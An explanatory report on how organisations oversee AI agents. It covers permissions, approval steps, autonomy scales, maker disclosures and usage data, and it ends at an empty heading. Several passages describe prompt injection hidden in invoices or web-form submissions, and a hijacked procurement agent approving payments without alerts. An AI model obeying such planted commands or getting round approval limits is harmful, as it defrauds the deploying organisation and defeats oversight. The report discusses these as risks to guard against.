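# Which decisions AI agents take on their own, and what organisations must know to oversee them

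## What it means for software to advise, to decide and to act

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let its output cause actions. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to answer in text. By itself it produces only text, but when connected to an email account, a customer database or a bank, it can send messages, edit records and make payments. Organisations use agents to approve refunds, update databases, screen job applicants and answer customers, often without a person deciding each step.

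The terms "AI agent" and "agentic AI" have no settled definitions. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "AI agents" for systems that perceive and act on their surroundings with a degree of autonomy, and "agentic AI" for several such agents working together on a larger goal over a longer time. For anyone overseeing one of these systems, how the organisation has set it up matters more than what it is called.

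A company that buys an assistant for its suppliers' invoices might choose among four set-ups. In the comment set-up, the assistant reads each invoice and writes a note for the clerk. In the draft set-up, it prepares the payment and a clerk releases it. In the threshold set-up, it pays sums under 500 euros and escalates the rest, meaning it passes them to a person. In the pay-all set-up, it pays everything and reports to the finance manager once a day. All four use the same model, but their configurations give it different autonomy levels, meaning how far the system can proceed without a person.

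### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle that engineers call the agent loop. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets it out step by step in its documentation for developers. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives nearly the same account of a coding agent made by OpenAI. Applied to invoices, it runs like this:

1. The software around the model assembles a text. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the conversation so far and the goal, for instance "process today's invoices".
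2. The model reads that text and produces either a final message or a tool call, which is one request to use a connected tool: open this invoice, look up that purchase order.
3. The surrounding software runs the tool call and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and chooses again. It may compare the invoice with the order, then request a payment.
5. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

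A simple question takes two or three rounds, but a complicated task can take dozens, and Bolin mentions hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user. One typed sentence can set off a long series of actions that nobody listed in advance. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, can cap the number of rounds or the money spent on running the model, but otherwise the loop runs until the model finishes.

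Bolin points out that because tool calls change things, an agent's output includes those changes as well as its closing message, and the changes are often the main part. A closing message that reads "I have paid 41 invoices" does not prove that 41 payments left the account. Overseers can check that in the bank's records and in the log, which stores the agent's inputs, tool calls and results.

A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the growing text nears that limit, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process. If a clerk types "ask me before you pay a new supplier" at nine in the morning, the model may no longer have that instruction at noon. Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the software inserts again with every request. This ensures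 that the model receives the rules each time, but not that it follows them.

### Permissions, credentials and approval steps

Controls take effect between steps 2 and 3, after the model has requested a tool call and before the software runs it. Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce these controls to what the agent can access and when it must ask for approval.

A permission is what the surrounding software technically allows an agent to do, whatever its instructions say. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a deployer writes three kinds of rule: "deny" blocks a tool call, "ask" holds it until a person answers, and "allow" lets it through. The software checks the rules in that order and applies the first one that matches, so a narrow "allow" cannot make an exception to a broad "deny". A company could apply the same scheme to invoices by denying any change to a supplier's bank details, asking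 about payments of 500 euros or more, and allowing the rest. It could also withhold the payment tool altogether, as in the comment set-up, where the model has no way to request a payment.

The "ask" rule creates an approval step, where the agent waits for a person to allow or refuse an action. The agent may continue the task after a refusal. In Claude Code's main conversation, a plain "No" stops the run, but if the user adds a comment, the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues working. When a rule blocks a tool call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and according to Anthropic it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Some of Claude Code's prompts also offer "Yes, and don't ask again". For many commands, that answer saves a standing rule for future sessions, so the user has changed the configuration,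 perhaps without realising it.

According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions shape what the model tries to do, but only the software's permissions determine what it may do. This distinction matters for the threshold set-up, because a company can build it in two ways that look identical on an ordinary day. It can write "pay only invoices under 500 euros" into the instructions, or it can make the software stop every larger payment. With only the written instruction, the agent could pay out 5,000 euros because it misread a decimal point or because of a prompt injection, in which an outsider hides commands in material that the agent will read, such as the small print of an invoice. The software limit would block the payment in either case.

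Even a limit enforced by software catches only the cases its author foresaw. Anthropic cautions that a rule against one command can miss the same command written in another form. Similarly, in accounts payable, a cap on individual payments can miss a bill for 1,200 euros that is split into three payments of 400.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give their holder access to a system. In the draft set-up, the clerk's credential can release the money but the assistant's cannot. In the pay-all set-up, the assistant's own credential is enough, and the bank will make any payment sent with it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical case like this. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email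 and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent, gains the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts, and the logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under a trusted identity.

The agencies conclude that an agent's access rights determine how much risk it can introduce. They want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when human approval is necessary, and they want that approval before any high-impact action. The pay-all set-up fails this standard because it would pay a large invoice without approval. The threshold set-up passes if the company can afford to lose 500 euros, the limit is built into the software, and small wrong payments cannot accumulate unnoticed.

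### Recommending, settling, carrying out

Much confusion about agents comes from failing to distinguish between advising, deciding and acting. Software advises when it produces output that a person can accept or ignore, such as "this invoice looks like a duplicate". It decides when it determines what will happen to the case, such as whether the supplier gets paid. It acts when it carries out the decision, such as by transferring the money.

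Software tools are usually divided into advisory and acting tools. The output of an advisory tool has no effect until a person acts on it, while an acting tool changes something outside itself without a further human step. This distinction covers only whether the system is set up to act, so it doesn't establish who decides the outcome.

A system can determine outcomes without acting. Suppose the assistant in the comment set-up marks every invoice "pay" or "hold", and the clerks, who have 300 invoices a day to get through, hold every invoice marked "hold". The assistant cannot make payments, but its marks determine which suppliers wait for their money. A credit score that a lender's staff always follow has the same effect, and courts have had to rule on when such a score legally counts as a decision.

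Just as often, software acts through real tools without deciding anything of consequence. An assistant does this when it confirms receipt of an invoice, files the document or sends a payment that a clerk has already approved.

A manager can tell from a system's configuration which actions the software can take without approval. Finding out whether the people who approve the other actions are really making the decisions requires evidence of what those people do. Suppose software drafts payments and clerks release them. If the clerks release every payment unchanged for a month, either the drafts were all correct or nobody was checking them, and the record of releases would look the same in both cases. The manager needs to know whether the clerks stopped the drafts that were wrong.

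### Five roles for the user

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had scales for measuring automation long before language models. One was Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the idea by rating a system separately on gathering information, analysing it, choosing a course of action and carrying it out. A machine could therefore be highly automated in its analysis and hardly at all in its actions.

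In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a five-level scale of autonomy based on the user's role. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the model's capability, and show this by taking one agent through all five levels with the same tools and request.

A person acting as an operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, and the agent acts only when called on or given approval. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can edit the agent's work or take over at any point. A consultant gives the agent preferences and expertise, while the agent plans and does most of the work. The consultant can request changes but may be unable to take over. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, lacks a credential or needs approval for a consequential action, and the approver can specify in advance which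 actions need approval. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

The four invoice set-ups fall on this scale as follows.

| Set-up | Who settles whether the supplier is paid | Who makes the payment | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | The clerk, unless the clerk always follows the note | The clerk | Operator |
| Draft | The clerk, if the clerk really checks | The clerk, by releasing it | Collaborator, if the clerk can correct the draft |
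| Threshold | The assistant under 500 euros, the clerk from 500 up | The assistant under 500 euros, the clerk from 500 up | Approver |
| Pay-all | The assistant | The assistant | Observer |

The draft set-up is the hardest to classify. Nothing happens without the user's approval, which fits the operator role, but an operator also plans the work, and here the assistant has done that. A clerk who can change the amount or take the invoice back from the assistant is a collaborator. If the clerk can only release or reject the payment, the clerk is an approver, and every payment counts as a consequential action that needs approval. None of the set-ups makes the user a consultant. A finance manager would be one if the assistant planned the month's payments and asked which suppliers to favour while cash was short.

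Assigning a system a single level can also hide differences between its decisions. In the threshold set-up, the clerk is an approver for large invoices and, at most, an observer for small ones, which may well be the majority. Feng and colleagues also note that approvers may lose interest and approve without looking, and that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. They add that if an agent needs only a simple click from the approver to produce a risky result, it is in practice about as risky as an agent that needs no click.

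Their scale measures how involved people are, but not what the agent can access. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised and do little harm, while an agent with access to everything may stop to ask at each step. The invoice set-ups differ in both respects. Going from comment to draft adds a tool, and going from draft to threshold adds the power to pay. Going from threshold to pay-all only removes the approval step, so an overseer who asks only about new tools would miss the change.

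The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's home-built agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' five roles and requires stricter governance as the level rises. Readers of product brochures should still check whether a role such as "consultant" refers to the person or the AI. In Feng and colleagues' scheme the person is the consultant, and the agent leads the work and consults them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, lists the five roles alongside another scale on which the AI is the "consultant" or the "collaborator". A consultant on that scale is an AI that takes a substantive part only when a person invokes it.

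### Four questions for any case

An overseer can ask the same four questions about any product, whatever its label: what the system could do, who decided, how a case reached a person, and whether anyone could explain the result afterwards. Suppose the assistant in the threshold set-up pays a 480-euro invoice that the company had already paid the week before.

The system's permissions and credentials at the time determine what it could do. Even if its instructions said "never pay twice", it is useful to know whether any software would have blocked a second payment to the same supplier for the same amount.

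No person looked at this invoice, but someone set the 500-euro limit and so decided that nobody would look at invoices like it. The organisation should record who set the limit, when and why.

A person learned of the case late, perhaps when the supplier rang to return the money. The escalation rule sorts only by amount, so it sends large invoices to the clerk, even ordinary ones, and lets small unusual ones through. A rule that also caught repeated invoice numbers would have sent this one to the clerk in time.

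To explain the payment afterwards, the company needs a log of the documents the model had, the tool calls it made and what those calls returned. If someone asks the assistant why it paid, it generates a new explanation, which may not match what happened. Running the invoice through again may not help, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents can act differently on identical prompts. They expect explanation to be hardest when several agents share the work, with one planning, one retrieving documents and one paying, and each has only a partial log. The company may then know that the money was sent but be unable to establish which component, or whose design choice, caused the payment.

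## Thirty agent products and what their makers disclose

Until an organisation runs an agent itself, most of what it can learn about the agent comes from the maker. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the makers of 30 prominent agents tell the public about their products.

The Index started with 95 candidates, found mainly by putting research questions to chatbots, and kept the products that passed three tests. First, the product had to be an agent that could work with limited oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things as well as read them, and handle varied tasks. Second, it had to be significant, as shown by a large number of web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Third, the public had to be able to use it for general purposes without software engineering skills. This last test excludes tools for a single profession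 and anything a company has built for itself, so an organisation's riskiest system may well be missing from the Index.

Twelve of the 30 products are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. Five, such as Perplexity's Comet, are browser agents that operate web pages or a device's screen. The other 13, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, are enterprise platforms that businesses use to build agents for sales, personnel or IT support.

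For each product, the researchers filled in 45 fields in six categories: the product, the company behind it, its technical capabilities, autonomy and control, its dealings with other systems and websites, and safety. They used only public information and ran no tests. For example, where they recorded that a product asks before making a payment, they relied on the maker's description and did not check that the product does so. The developers had four weeks to correct the drafts. Only 23% replied, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

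The entries describe the products as they stood on 31 December 2025, and several have changed since. In June 2026 the AI Agent Index home page still presented the 2025 edition, and the conference version that Staufer and colleagues published that month has the same headline figures. The website invites corrections, but its summary of the findings lists none. A buyer should therefore use the Index to work out what to ask, then read the maker's current documentation.

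### An agent under construction and the same agent at work

The researchers rated autonomy using the five user roles that Feng and colleagues proposed, from 1, where the user is the operator, to 5, where the user can only observe.

Chat products are mostly at levels 1 to 3, because the agent carries out one set of actions and then waits for the next message. But the level can change within one product. Ordinary chat is level 1, while a "deep research" function in the same window can reach levels 3 to 5, and users may not realise which requests will lead to real actions. Browser agents operate at levels 4 to 5. After sending a request to Comet, a user has no easy way to step in until the agent finishes. Some other browser agents stop for logins and payments.

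Enterprise platforms have two autonomy ratings. While someone is designing an agent, choosing its tools and writing its rules, the platform works at level 1 or 2. After deployment, the agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a changed record. Staufer and colleagues name six of the 13 platforms for which they documented this split: Glean, Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI's AgentKit.

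The gap matters because buyers mostly see the design phase. In a demonstration or a trial, someone at the screen sends the agent a test case and looks at the result. A manager who approves the purchase on that basis has seen the product operate at level 1 or 2 but may then run it at level 5.

In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a business can give its agent an event trigger, which starts the agent when, for example, a new file appears or a set time has passed. According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, the agent's builder has to start each test by hand until the agent is published. After that, the agent reacts every time the event occurs. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains that triggers run on the builder's credentials, so users of a published agent may get at data through it that they could not open themselves. Microsoft warns the builder of this before publication, and administrators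 can block event triggers. A later Microsoft notice, reproduced by the IT firm itelio, announced a preview from 30 July 2026 of triggers that run on the end user's credentials instead, so buyers now have to ask whose credentials an agent's triggers use.

The Index's other example is Breeze, from the customer-management company HubSpot. Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, though the person who builds an agent can change that. Agents that start automatically, which Staufer and colleagues put at level 5, can run in background workflows without approval. HubSpot's *Run agents using workflows* describes how a workflow can start an agent, pass it information and use its output to update records. The approval default therefore doesn't cover every agent that updates customer records.

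### What the makers leave out

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 products. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them. Enterprise platforms had the highest share of empty safety entries, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with all eight fields filled.

The most serious omission is testing of the agents themselves. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy (a different 13 from the enterprise platforms) and finds that makers disclose a safety evaluation of the agent for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Across all 30 products, makers disclose no internal safety results for 25, and there is no public information about outside testing for 23.

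Many makers can cite tests of the underlying model, but these reveal little about how an agent will behave when it can also edit records and send email. Its behaviour depends on its tools, its memory and the rules around it, many of which the customer chooses. Security certificates also reveal little about this behaviour. HubSpot holds several, but they mainly concern how the company protects data. It has also had outside specialists try to break into Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for those tests.

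Four of the thirty products run autonomously with no documented way for the user to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, Breeze, watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

Some companies may test their agents and keep the results private, so an empty field doesn't prove that a maker did no testing. A buyer can ask to see the results, which are most useful if the agent was tested with roughly the tools, triggers and approval settings that the buyer intends to use.

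### Reading the code instead

Someone with access to an agent's code can check its set-up without relying on the maker's description. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for agents. They read the code that connects the model to its tools, without running the applications, and scored five attributes, two for the impact an agent can have and three for the oversight people have over it.

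| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Specific tools, set up in advance | Can run any code |
| Impact: environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A sealed-off area that protects the host computer | The internet and the host computer |
| Oversight: order of steps | Fixed in advance | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | Flexible, with no limit |
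| Oversight: human involvement | Always asks a person | Asks only whether to stop | Never asks |
| Oversight: visibility | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Eight of the ten applications were in the highest band for actions, and seven were in the highest band for human involvement. All ten had logs, although a log that helps a programmer find a fault may be no use to the person supervising the agent.

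Inspecting the code is inexpensive, and because the agent isn't running, it can't cause harm during the test. Inspection can also expose approval steps that are weaker than they sound. AutoGen has a setting that makes an agent ask a person after every step, but if the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay without an answer. In an application called Dream Team, one component consults a person, but the components that carry out the work do not. An inspector who only searched the code for a human approval step would find one and might miss these weaknesses.

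Three raters scored each application and agreed least about actions, the attribute an overseer most needs to get right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools or use a second framework, so there may be no single list of everything an agent can do.

Cihon and colleagues list four other things that even a careful reader cannot see in an agent's code: behaviour that appears only in real conditions, adjustments the agent makes in response to users, its dependence on outside data or networks, and how its actions change its surroundings over time. Their method also does not assess whether the person giving approval is competent to give it.

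Most buyers can't use the method, since 23 of the 30 products in the Index are fully closed source. But they can read the settings screens, which provide much of the same information. The defaults deserve particular attention. Cihon and colleagues found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's defaults, though one application, Composio, consistently overrode the one that confines code to a sealed-off area.

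### Classifying an organisation's own tools

An organisation can put its own agents in order with an inventory, a list of its AI systems with what each can do and who answers for it. The person who compiles it needs the settings screens, an hour with whoever set each system up, and seven questions:

1. Which system is this, and who answers for it?
2. Which credentials does it hold, and whose are they?
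3. What can it write, send, pay or delete?
4. What starts it?
5. Which approval steps are switched on today?
6. Who can change these settings?
7. What can somebody undo, and how?

Some suppliers make the third question easier to answer. HubSpot, for instance, sorts its agents' tools into "Get data", "Generate" and "Take action". Only "Take action" tools change records, publish content or trigger changes in the system.

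HubSpot's *Set up and use the prospecting agent*, updated in October 2026, describes a sales agent that looks for likely customers and writes to them. Users give it sets of instructions called plays. A furniture supplier might have one play for people its staff met at a trade fair and another for visitors to its website.

| Question | Trade-fair play | Website play |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for it | Head of sales | Nobody named |
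| Credentials | The mailbox of each contact's salesperson | The managing director's mailbox |
| What it can send | Up to four emails per contact, with a meeting link | Up to four emails per contact, with a price list |
| What starts it | A salesperson adds a contact | A visitor submits a form |
| Approval step | "Review emails" | "Send without review" |
| Who can change the settings | Anyone with access to the agent | Anyone with access to the agent |
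| What staff can undo | They can remove a contact by hand, but not recall an email | They need a separate workflow to remove a contact, and cannot recall an email |
| User's role | Collaborator, who can edit the drafts | Observer |

Both plays belong to one product on one subscription, but one drafts and the other acts. A single inventory line for "prospecting agent" would obscure that difference, so each configured agent needs a separate line.

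In the website play, a stranger can trigger an email from the managing director by filling in a form. The agent also uses recent form submissions when it writes, so an outsider might be able to hide a prompt injection in one.

The row about settings deserves more attention. HubSpot requires the same permission to use the agent as to set it up. A salesperson tired of checking drafts could apparently switch the trade-fair play to "Send without review", and HubSpot's instructions don't mention needing anyone else's approval. The head of sales would still believe that staff read every email.

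Switching the review back on may not help immediately. According to HubSpot, changes to a play apply only to newly added contacts, while existing contacts continue under the old version. If the website play sent a wrong price on Monday, correcting the play on Tuesday would leave Monday's contacts on the faulty version. Someone would have to remove them or pause the agent's use of paid credits, and pausing requires a billing permission that a sales manager may not have.

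The compiler should also mark which limits are only instructions. HubSpot's cap on the number of emails applies regardless of what the user types, but a user who enters "do not write to existing customers" in the advanced instructions box is only giving the agent an instruction.

The answers differ for a rival product, Microsoft's Sales Development agent, which is available in preview. The agent can have its own user account and role in the customer database. It starts sending messages as soon as a user types "Go live", unless the user has restricted its hours. It also marks leads as qualified or disqualified based on their replies, so it decides which prospects a salesperson will follow up. A user can tell it to stop taking new leads from the database, but it will continue writing to people it has already contacted. Stopping everything requires a separate pause command, so staff should learn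 the difference in advance.

Once the inventory is complete, the supplier should start with the entries where an agent can do something irreversible and no approval step is on, which here means the website play. It could switch on review, name somebody responsible and restrict who may edit the play. It should date every entry, because the settings can change in an afternoon. It should also record the settings themselves rather than a label such as "low risk", since employers who classify their own tools have reasons to prefer a lower-risk label.

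### Agents that nobody reported

An inventory contains only the systems somebody knows about. Staff also use AI without their employer's approval, usually called *shadow AI*, and surveys leave little doubt that this is common. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on work computers, cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people. In it, 58% of employees regularly used AI tools for work, more often free public tools than ones their employer provided. Some 44% admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

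A Deloitte survey of UK workers found a much lower figure, with almost one in ten saying they had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of (Claims Journal, *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds*, 2026). The two results are compatible, because an employee can break a policy while using an approved tool, such as by pasting in confidential data. Both surveys also rely on people admitting to something they may prefer to hide.

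These figures cover all kinds of AI tools, and most of that use is probably chat. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) looked specifically for unapproved agents in 27 organisations that run critical infrastructure. All but one reported unapproved use of public AI tools, including by administrators with elevated access, and the exception credited early and comprehensive blocking. None reported an unapproved agent. That is mildly reassuring, but participants could report only what they had noticed. There is no sound estimate of how many unapproved agents exist.

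Some unlisted agents will be inside products that the organisation has approved. An employee who is allowed to use Copilot Studio can build an agent, connect it to a mailbox and publish it without any change to the software licence. Asking staff helps, but the answers will be incomplete because 61% of employees conceal their use of AI. Whoever compiles the inventory should also check the administrators' records of which applications hold credentials to the organisation's mailboxes, files and databases, and ask about any that are missing from the inventory.

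## What agents do in practice: a million recorded actions and 25 organisations

An inventory lists what an organisation's agents could do. Finding out what they actually do, and how often a person is involved, requires studying records of their work, and the companies that run the models hold many of these records. Anthropic, one of these companies, published an analysis of its own records in February 2026, titled *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*.

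### Two sets of records

The broader set is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from systems that Anthropic's customers built on its Claude models. It covers thousands of customers in many industries. Each tool call came with its instructions and the conversation up to that point, but Anthropic could not reliably link one request to the next. It could see that an agent was about to edit a file, for example, but could not follow the job from start to finish.

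The other set consists of whole sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic could see when the agent started, when it stopped and when the user stepped in, so it could study how people supervise an agent and how their habits change. But the sessions cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly to write software.

For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying data, so Claude classified each tool call. The researchers checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

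| Claude's classification | Share of tool calls | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Part of software engineering | Nearly 50% | Nearly 500,000 |
| From an agent with at least one visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | 80% | 800,000 |
| A person apparently involved in some way | 73% | 730,000 |
| Apparently irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% | 8,000 |

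The last percentage looks small partly because agents look up a lot of information before they change anything. A support agent might read a customer's message, find the order, check the refund policy, look up the customer's history and send a reply. Only the last of these five tool calls is irreversible, but every customer receives a reply. Coding agents also lower the percentage, because they make long series of file edits that a programmer can undo. Anthropic cautions that sampling by tool call gives such work more weight than its share of deployments.

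An organisation therefore can't assume that the 0.8% figure applies to its own agents. It can take a week of its logs, mark the tool calls that nobody could undo, and count how many of them a person approved beforehand.

Some irreversible actions carry little risk. A meeting reminder, for example, cannot be unsent but rarely does harm. Retrieving a patient's medical records changes nothing, yet it was among the riskiest groups of actions in the sample, with an average risk score of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

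The figure for human involvement could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked a selection of classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. This could happen when the text contained a user's message that the agent was only analysing. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, which would leave at least 270,000 tool calls in the sample without a person. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

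### Less human involvement in harder tasks

Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code. That share fell to 67% on the most complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws.

Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. Anthropic could not test the second explanation on its customers' systems because it did not know how experienced their users were.

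Some of the difference may also come from tests. The classifications do not separate real work from tests of a model's abilities, and several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security tests. An agent that looks for security flaws in a test environment may have no supervisor because nothing real is at stake.

If the difference also holds for real work, a pilot that uses only easy cases will overstate how closely people will supervise the agent later. A clerk who checks each step of a three-step task may not do so when the task has sixty steps.

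### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, so the agent never waited for their permission. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic measured this by turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

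Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign of active monitoring. It says new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would slow agents down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells such an agent.

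The data fit other explanations too. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they found annoying. An agent that doesn't stop for permission may also do more work in a turn, which gives the user more to interrupt.

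The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Occasional users, who might supervise differently, are missing from that group. Because both trends are averages, the users who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt.

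Users' reasons for interrupting agents give only limited support to the idea that they monitor them carefully, because many interruptions had nothing to do with stopping a dangerous action. In 32% of cases, users wanted to supply missing technical context or make a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Other users already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

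None of this gives a catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer stops. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many turns were going wrong, including those that nobody interrupted. One way to find out is to plant errors, as Anthropic later did in an experiment with paid testers.

Monitoring also becomes more demanding as agents work for longer, because a user who relies on interrupting them has to pay attention the whole time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, before shortening somewhat.

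### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic grouped the reasons for these stops:

- To offer a choice between approaches: 35%
- To gather diagnostic information or test results: 21%
- To clarify a vague or incomplete request: 13%
- To ask for missing credentials or access: 12%
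- To get approval or confirmation before an action: 11%

Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval. Most of the others were about how to do the work or what the agent needed for it.

Anthropic considers such stops an important kind of oversight and trains its models to make them. It also acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may explain some of the stops. An overseer should not count these questions as approval steps, because no rule in the software makes the model ask them.

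### Newer figures, and figures from elsewhere

The February study covers late 2025 and early 2026. A later analysis, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A manager who reads only the user's instructions will miss most of the decisions about how the work was done. The more a user knew about the subject, the more work the agent did per instruction.

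The default setting has also changed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user had set a different default. In this mode, an automated classifier checks tool calls, so the user no longer has to approve each one. Enterprise customers still had to opt in at that point. The February figures for new users therefore reflect a default that many new users no longer start with.

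Even before the change, Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏* (2026).

All these figures come from one provider, and customers of other providers may use agents differently. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a few AI laboratories hold most data on real use, and that their published analyses often address questions the laboratories chose themselves. It has run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of Claude's usage data, though Anthropic still collected the data.

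Public software repositories provide evidence of agent use that does not depend on one model provider. Stein (2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. All of the tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something, and used download counts to estimate how much people used each kind.

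Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of use. This is consistent with Anthropic's 0.8%, because most changes, such as edits to a file, can be undone. The two studies also count different things. A download shows that somebody obtained a tool, but not that an agent called it, and a tool downloaded once may be called a million times.

Stein also rated the stakes, using a US database of occupations that scores the impact of decisions in each job. Most tools that change something were for medium-stakes work such as building websites or editing documents. Tools for financial transactions were a fast-growing exception. Software tools made up 90% of downloads, a much larger share than in Anthropic's sample, but programmers look for tools in public repositories, while a tool that a bank builds for its own agents would not appear there.

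### What 25 organisations reported

Usage data show what agents do, but seldom why an organisation limits them. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with people who build and run these systems. Researchers contacted 74 organisations and interviewed 25 of them, in 11 countries. Those interviewed included Microsoft, Deutsche Telekom, Rakuten and Germany's digital ministry.

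None of the 25 organisations reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports that many used checkpoints, where an agent works alone up to a set point and then waits for a person's review or approval. *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the paper, adds that organisations commonly required approval for actions they could not reverse, such as payments and data deletion.

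The examples cover a wide range of work:

- **Software and security:** agents write, test and review code, look for vulnerabilities and support the response to incidents.
- **Office work:** agents summarise meetings, draft proposals and compare new regulations with internal policies.
- **Field work:** agents schedule maintenance technicians and let workers whose hands are busy look up or enter information by talking.
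- **Customer support:** an agent analyses an enquiry, searches internal documents and drafts a reply, which an employee corrects and sends.
- **Finance:** agents combine market data, regulatory filings and internal risk models for analysts, mostly in pilots or experiments.
- **Telecoms:** agents predict demand from large events and adjust network capacity.
- **Retail:** agents help customers from product search through to payment.
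- **Government:** an agent sorts incoming letters and works out which legal provisions apply to a query.

The support agent in this list is an advisory tool, while the network agent is an acting tool if it adjusts capacity itself. The government agent may in effect decide cases if officials always accept its choice of legal provision.

"No unrestricted autonomy" is also an easy standard to meet. An assistant that can only pay invoices is still restricted, even if it pays every one without approval. The interviews record what organisations reported about themselves, without independent measurement. All the participants were already working with agents, and nine of the 25 were Japanese. Two-thirds of the organisations contacted did not take part, and those with weak controls had little reason to do so.

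Later reports to the OECD suggest that setting limits is more common than examining a whole system. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) reviewed reports from 31 organisations under a framework for developers of advanced AI, and found that 26 built or deployed agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments that covered the agent's tools, data, connected systems and surroundings as well as the model. Small organisations can also look beyond the model. One very small firm checks what each AI tool can reach and what it could do without human action.

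### How engineers limit agents at work

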